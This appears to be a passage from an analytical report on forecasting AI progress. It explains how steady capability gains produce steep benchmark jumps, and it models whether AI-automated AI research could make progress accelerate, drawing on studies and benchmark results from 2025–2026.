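A shortage of training data could also limit spending on compute. According to the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to DeepMind's models, limited data accounted for about two-thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. The formula implies that a developer with a hundred times the compute could halve the avoidable loss by making both the model and the dataset ten times larger. Without more text, putting all the compute into a larger model would cut the loss by only 27%, and even an arbitrarily large model could not cut it by much more than a third.

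Better methods can ease the shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for the view that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as adding data. If so, a fixed collection of text becomes more useful as methods improve, and data need not become a bottleneck. Millidge argues instead that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make future gains depend on finding or making better data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what companies spend on data, so it is hard to tell which view fits current practice.

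Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives only a one-off gain. Material for later training, such as reinforcement learning problems, is easier to expand, and AI systems can help design it. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suggested that the best use of most AI workers would be to produce training data. A company would have large groups of them work on hard problems, then train the next model to imitate their combined results.

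This works best where a computer can check the answer. Another interviewee pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need measurements from the physical world, and these arrive far more slowly than AI can think. In those fields, the most useful purchase might be a laboratory that runs physical experiments faster. AI could therefore become very good at improving algorithms while a lack of data still limits its progress at other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as an acceleration in narrow capabilities only.

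## How steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability

A model's test score can jump even when the model improves at a steady pace, because scores don't rise in proportion to capability. On a hard test, a model scores close to zero until its capability nears the difficulty of the questions. Its score then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%, where further improvement no longer shows.

### From capability to score

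The S-shaped curve behind the ECI, Epoch AI's merged scale of capability, is called the logistic function. Written out in full, it is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The table shows the expected scores for models whose capability rises by 14 points a year, the pace since late 2024.

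| Year | ECI | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.4 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 131.4 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 159.4 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 173.4 | 99.7% | 90% |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, yet two of the four years account for 90 percentage points of the gain on ARC-AGI. The jump disappears if the score is converted to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds on ARC-AGI multiply by about 19 every year. Going from 20% to 80% takes 13 ECI points (11 months) on ARC-AGI and 35 points (two and a half years) on WeirdML.

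Real scores follow such curves loosely. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, scored 7% on a mock mathematics olympiad test, and GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 144, scored 87%. On GSM8K, a much easier set of school problems, scores rose from 9% to 92% over about 30 ECI points. But two models with ECIs near 139, less than a point apart, scored 40% and 74% on the olympiad test, so the curve predicts when scores will rise better than it predicts any one model's score.

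*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, whereas a score of 95% leaves an error of 4 points. Scores near zero are just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the curve. If they are right, forecasters who rely on those estimates would expect scores to start rising steeply later than they actually will.

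*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of task difficulties. As a model improves, its score rises fastest where many tasks have similar difficulty. The time horizon can jump for the same reason, even though it has no upper limit. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes, so a steadily improving model would cross that range quickly, and its time horizon could grow more than tenfold with little change in capability.

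### Long tasks and small errors

Long tasks produce steep curves of their own. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability s, and a single error ruins the result, then:

chance of completing the task = s^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
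| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gain is less than one percentage point, and a test of single steps might not detect it. On a 100-step task, the model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding about nine times in ten.

The longest task that the model completes half the time has about 0.69 / (1 − s) steps, where 1 − s is the error rate per step. This is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length. An exponential rise in time horizons could therefore come from error rates that fall by the same proportion each year, without any new kind of ability.

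*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. Tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes tasks of about 55 minutes half the time, so this predicts 18 minutes at 80%, and METR measured about 20. One close match is weak evidence, since other curves fit too. But if the pattern held at higher reliability, the same model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a human about 48 seconds or less.

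In practice, an error on one step can affect later steps, and agents can repair their mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate of later steps in models that did not reason step by step, while a reasoning model stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but learns to catch and fix nine errors in ten. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, although it is no better at any single step. Kwa and colleagues name greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons for the growth in time horizons. However, a model that reconsiders its work sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

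### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over these effects in the early 2020s, when larger language models seemed to acquire some skills all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters. Wei's team documented dozens of such cases, but also raised the possibility that strict scoring was hiding gradual progress.

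Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made that possibility their main thesis in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). An arithmetic answer is several tokens long, and exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, so the score behaves like s^n in the table above. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

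If the scoring rule fully explained sudden gains, the smoothly falling training loss should predict when each skill will appear. Later work found that it sometimes does. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast of accuracy on a set of school science questions. The researchers first used small training runs to predict how much probability the largest model would give to the correct answers. They then converted this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, fitted partly to older and larger models. The forecast covered a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

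Other results were less favourable to the "mirage" view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, whatever their size. But on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when it was scored with continuous measures that give partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task performance and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

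Schaeffer's team was right that a sharp rise in a score is poor evidence of a sharp change in the model. Wei's team was also right that new abilities are hard to predict in practice. The S-shaped curve for a task can be fitted well only after some models have begun to succeed at it, and by then much of the warning time has passed.

### Two benchmarks that filled up in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%.

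The ECI rose far less sharply. Its best score was 158.6 in early March, and Epoch AI's newsletter put Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. That is a gain of about 15 points in eight months, compared with about 9 on the earlier trend. Epoch AI's trend line had pointed to 168 for mid-November, with 174 at the top of its 90% range. The index was about five months ahead of the trend.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks much less abrupt with the two measures side by side. The July score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

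| Model | Released | ECI | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 7.8% | 0.085 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 79% | 3.8 |

The odds rose 17-fold between the first and second models, which are 6 ECI points apart, and 20-fold between the second and third, which are 8 points apart. A single logistic curve with a slope of about 0.4 passes near all three. On that curve, going from 20% to 80% takes only about 7 points, or six months at the usual pace. Four models are too few to establish the curve, and each ECI score has an error of a few points, but these figures can be explained without a jump in general capability.

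ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless describes that model as a "step-function change", and it explains why scores on this test should rise steeply. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the level. Frontier models show a "binary-like pattern", although ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games long before it could solve them efficiently. Once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The obstacle is working out the rules, and a model that fails to do so scores almost nothing.

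The testing setup also had a very large effect. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was told to do. With software that kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two changes had roughly tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The early models therefore failed partly because they could not remember what they had already worked out.

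The ECI can rise smoothly even when one skill makes a real jump, because the index averages over many skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single score can rank people and models correctly on both tests. A sudden gain in the ability to learn from exploration would barely move an index made up largely of mathematics, coding and reasoning tests.

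Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems can take a specialist days, rose more slowly but just as far. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Over the same 14 months, the best ECI score rose from 147.5 to 169.

The two examples in *A benchmark is a sensor* imply a curve for this test with a slope of about 0.2 and a difficulty of 161.6. The curve gives 5% at an ECI of 147.5, which was the score at launch, and 82% at 169, so steady general progress accounts for most of the rise. GPT-6 Astra also solved most of the problems the curve predicted it would miss. The model may be unusually strong at mathematics, or the curve may be wrong near the top, where the simple method used to calculate it works least well, according to the essay.

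The first and last scores come from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But models in July 2025 also failed nearly all the problems that had no errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. But GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved all or nearly all of those that OpenAI had not seen.

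Forecasters did not expect such a high score. In a copy of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and their median was about 68%. On a curve with a slope of 0.2, 68% and 90% are 7 ECI points apart, which is six months of progress. When a test is on the steep part of its curve, a modest error in predicting the timing of progress leads to a large error in predicting the score.

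### Sometimes right and always right

The same model can seem to have an ability or lack it, depending on how often it has to succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers used six attempts at each question to estimate the chance that a model answers correctly on one try, at least once in 16 tries spread over a family, and on all 16 of those tries.

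| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 8 points on a single try and by 24 points when every answer had to be right. The score on the most lenient measure was already at its maximum.

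These results also contradict the assumption that errors are independent. If they were, a model that is right 91.2% of the time would answer only 23% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts, but Opus 5.5 managed 63%. Its errors cluster on particular questions, and it is dependable on the rest. Across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in consistency to questions a model always fails and half to questions it sometimes fails. More reasoning mainly improves consistency. Moving Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum effort raised its all-16 score from 35% to 68%, while its at-least-once score stayed close to 100%.

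The gaps are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions in each family correctly.

### Thresholds of usefulness

A jump produced by the scoring rule can still matter, because all-or-nothing scoring often matches what the user needs. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly says that the linear scale of its index does not mean that the things people care about change linearly with the score.

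Suppose a company pays a person $50 to do a task and loses $1,000 whenever a mistake goes unnoticed. If AI does the task at negligible cost and succeeds with probability P, the company gains 50 − 1,000 × (1 − P) dollars each time. It loses $50 per task at 90% reliability, breaks even at 95% and gains $40 at 99%. If the task has 100 steps, going from 90% to 99% requires raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99%. The company goes from using no AI for this work to using it for all of it, and its costs really do change, even though the underlying improvement was small and gradual.

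An attacker trying to break into computer systems may need to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is closer to at least 1 success in 16 attempts than to 16 in 16. If each attempt costs $10 and a success is worth $1,000, attacks become profitable once more than 1% of attempts succeed. At a success rate of 0.1%, each success costs $10,000 on average, and at 2% it costs $500. A safety test of 100 attempts would most likely record no successes at the lower rate and about two at the higher, so the scores would look almost equally reassuring even though attacks are profitable only at the higher rate. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failed attempts go unpunished. If a failure raises the alarm, the attacker needs to be reliable too.

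As a model improves, it therefore becomes useful to different people at different times, depending on how reliable they need it to be. Attackers and mathematicians can begin early, since they can try repeatedly and check the results, while a hospital or a bank may have to wait for several more halvings of the error rate. If a thousand buyers need a thousand different levels of reliability, total use across the economy rises gradually. Human checking smooths the rise further, because it makes a partly reliable system worth having. An abrupt change across the economy would require many valuable tasks to have nearly the same threshold, or many tasks to depend on a single one.

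## When AI does the research: the conditions for acceleration

An AI system that does AI research well can help build its own successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

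AI research would accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to reach. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example. Suppose AI programs do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. After four years, speed would be infinite. But the example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and in chip research each doubling now takes far more people than it once did.

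In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked what return a mind gets when it invests its thinking in improving itself. He drew on human evolution, chess programs and economic growth to argue that an intelligence explosion would happen and might last years or only seconds.

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view in a public debate in 2008. If most innovation is small and comes from many places, as Hanson thinks, a single system working on itself would have to outdo a whole world of researchers whose ideas it would normally borrow. He was objecting to the idea that one project would suddenly pull far ahead, but he did expect machine intelligence to speed up the world economy as a whole. Recent models mostly deal with whether progress would speed up at all, rather than who would lead.

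### The basic condition

Sceptics have often doubted that AI could improve computer chips fast enough to cause an explosion. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that better software might be enough, since it gets more out of the chips that already exist. Jones's equation shows what this would take:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort (R) rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

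growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. At r = 1, the extra research that each improvement makes possible exactly offsets the greater difficulty of the next.

A tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^(λ(1 − 1/r)). The table assumes λ = 1 and gives the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value.

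| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a 10-fold rise in A | 0.37 | 1 | 1.47 | 3.2 |
| After a 100-fold rise | 0.14 | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| After a 1,000-fold rise | 0.05 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Years for ten doublings, if the first takes one year | 53 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so they allow for a thousandfold gain within a few years or one that takes half a century. A smaller λ makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually, but doesn't change which of the two happens. At r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in A makes growth only 1.21 times as fast.

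The derivation also assumes that labour is the only input. If research also needs experimental compute, and the supply of compute is fixed, the return to extra labour alone has to exceed 1, and that return is lower.

When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date in the equation. At r = 1.2, this happens after 9.2 years if the first doubling takes one year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this results partly from treating progress as continuous. A real feedback loop runs in rounds, because people or AI systems must build and train a new model before it can contribute.

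Suppose the gain in each round is the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million in the fourth round. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity halfway through the first round. With separate rounds, the level always stays finite unless the rounds shrink towards zero length quickly enough. Training runs and experiments can get shorter, but surely not without limit. Progress could still speed up enormously before reaching that limit, so this argument rules out infinite growth, but the r > 1 condition still applies.

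### How much progress could fit into a year?

The condition determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after AI replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed in the simulation. Software improves in doublings, and each doubling takes a different time from the last:

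next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

r is the return to extra research labour, and p, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, measures how much extra labour speeds up research at any one moment. r falls by a fixed amount after every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. Three other assumptions have most of the influence on the results.

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
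|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research labour at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. About 40% of runs had at least three years of progress within four months, and about 10% had at least ten. A year of progress here means a year of combined improvement in chips and software at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software would have to improve at six times its usual pace to produce three years of progress in one year.

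The feedback loop affects these results less than one might expect. The assumed range for the initial speed-up alone gives a 60% chance of a pace more than six times the usual one and a 17% chance of more than 20 times, nearly the same as the final results. Over the first year, runs that speed up further and runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out. If r stayed at its median of 1.2, with p at 0.3, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace doubled.

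The initial speed-up is therefore the most important assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Estimates based on interviews and surveys of researchers imply that software progress would become 10 to 28 times faster. A simple formula gives 15 times, the product of a factor of 2.8 for the number of AI copies and 5.5 for their speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements. The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 1. If it were 0.5, with labour and compute weighted equally, extra labour could at most double research effort.

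The median for r is the result of a chain of adjustments to a measured value from computer vision.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Measured value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing, so there are no new scales to find methods for | 1.7 |
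| Researchers use up easy improvements before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. If the factor were 1.7 and the other steps changed r by the same proportions as before, r would end at about 1.0. Without the adjustment, r would end at 0.6 and progress would slow from the start.

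The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to replace researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, with a range of 100-fold to a millionfold. They then guess how far a learning system could surpass the brain. The largest part of this guess, a gain of up to 100,000-fold from more training data, comes from applying a formula for language models to the brain's synapses. By comparison, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years.

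Critics have complained that the model's mathematical detail makes it seem that there is more evidence than there is, especially about the limits. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Because the limits are uncertain, their range for them could also be too narrow at the top, which would make very large explosions more likely than they estimate. They roughly calculate about a one-in-five chance of outcomes faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress.

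Some of the simplifications matter little. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new model changes the results by no more than two percentage points. Assuming that AI takes over research gradually leaves the chance of three years' progress in one year at about 60%, but raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, mainly because that version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

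### A condition that can be measured today

Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues start instead from the present, when people and AI share the work, and ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three terms:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit rise in ln A) > 1

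They set r at 1 and the last term, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of effective compute, at 6.5. A 1% rise in A therefore raises the ECI by 0.065 points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, effort also rises by 1%, which at r = 1 is just enough to produce another 1% rise in A. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

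To see how close companies are to meeting the condition, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. With that figure, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what the condition requires. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

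The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Staff estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The fourfold figure also describes people's work, while much of research is running experiments. If labour is a third of research effort and σ is 1, quadrupling labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

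The threshold is also uncertain. The table gives the gain in research effort needed per ECI point for different values of the other two terms.

| | ECI slope of 6.5 | ECI slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 19% | 31% |
| r = 1 | 15% | 25% |
| r = 2 | 8% | 13% |

The slope of 4 comes from comparing large and small models built with the same recipe. At r = 2 and a slope of 6.5, even the average of 9% would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. Most combinations still put the threshold well above 9%, so the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, though not secure.

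Researchers have barely measured the middle term, which is how much research effort changes as AI capability improves. Productivity studies compare people with and without AI, but the condition depends on how much difference it makes to replace one AI model with a slightly better one. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring this with randomised trials.

They also suggest an indirect estimate. If a company spends efficiently, the response equals the share of its research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies. An older study implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI systems. At the low end of the range, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company has published its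 share. The factor comes from models and tasks of 2023 or earlier, so this is weak evidence, but it also points to a response below the threshold.

### Loops through other research and through revenue

Better AI can also help design chips, and it earns money that pays for more of them. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) mainly argue that several such feedback loops, each too weak to accelerate progress alone, may do so together.

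For example, suppose that a 1% rise in the quality of software increases the yearly improvement in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, and that a 1% rise in the quality of chips increases the yearly improvement in chips by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. On its own, each would slow down in percentage terms, because its yearly gain would grow more slowly than its level. But if both rise by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, and both accelerate. With more sectors, the effects form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies its own growth, exceeds 1. In this example it is 1.1.

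Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to revenue. Greater capability brings in money, which buys training compute and data for larger models, and compute for research. In their version, the strengths of the revenue loops add to the strength of the research loop, and the total has to exceed 1. They have not estimated this total, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per ECI point. If revenue buys compute in proportion, the loop from revenue through training compute has a strength of 0.51 (0.078 × 6.5). If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the loop from revenue through research adds 0.34. Adding 0.56 for the research loop brings the total to 1.4, well above the threshold.

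That figure is too high because it counts all revenue growth as the result of better models, when some of it comes from customers finding uses for abilities that AI already has. If only half of the growth is due to better models, the total is almost exactly 1. A large data centre also takes years to build, and revenue cannot keep tripling once it is a sizeable part of the economy. Investors pay for much of the expansion in the meantime, so it could grow faster than revenue or stop abruptly. Progress that speeds up in this way might look the same to a customer as self-sustaining acceleration, but it does not meet the definition, which holds hardware fixed.

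### Narrow and broad acceleration

All these calculations treat capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds. Narrow capability is the ability to improve AI algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to do the many other kinds of work in the economy. The research loop depends only on narrow capability, so AI could keep getting better at making itself more efficient while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grows no faster than before.

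Broad capability depends on how much of each gain in efficiency carries over to it. Suppose each 1% rise in A speeds up the growth of A by 0.2%, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If the share that carries over also falls by 0.3% with each 1% rise, growth in broad capability slows by 0.1%. A shortage of data from the physical world could cause such a fall.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, software and games. It might then spread further, because AI that is good only at optimising algorithms could discover a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

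A narrow acceleration could look like a general one on the ECI, because the index leans towards mathematics, coding and reasoning. A narrow acceleration would also limit the revenue loop, since customers outside the software industry pay mostly for broad capability.

### Cheaper AI workers or more capable ones

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

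If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people limit research effort, and if it only learns new tasks, the fixed stock of chips limits that effort. Tadepalli therefore calculates one return for AI becoming cheaper and another for it learning new tasks, and shows that self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1. The lower return determines the eventual pace.

The return for efficiency is Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07. To calculate the other return, he needed the rate at which AI takes over research tasks. Nobody has measured that rate directly, so he estimated it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

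The lengths of METR's own tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software, the only part that would continue with fixed chips. The return for capability is then:

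(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.5

The 1.31 is a parameter of the distribution of task lengths. The yearly growth rates, in natural-log units, are 1.93 for time horizons and 0.86 for research staff. The 0.39 is 1 − σ, which represents how much unfinished tasks hold back the rest.

Both returns exceed 1 on these central estimates, but the return for efficiency only slightly. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges of the inputs.

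| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Only the return for capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only the return for efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. He is more confident that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

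Forecasters should therefore watch the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, which in Tadepalli's model is a better guide to whether progress will sustain itself than the new abilities that attract the most attention. This result depends heavily on using time horizons as a proxy for the share of research that AI can do. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and a short decision about which project to pursue may be harder to automate than a long programming job. If AI is taking over research tasks more slowly than the horizons imply, capability could be the obstacle after all.

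The model also assumes that AI never takes over research completely, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as if it were only cheaper. Both simplifications could make acceleration look less likely than it is. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could make acceleration look more likely than it is. Including it would lower the return for efficiency to about 0.8, and one of the two conditions would then fail.

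## What measurements inside AI companies show

Anyone can test a released model, but AI companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 some published part of it, and Anthropic let METR, the evaluator that introduced the time horizon metric, examine its internal records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

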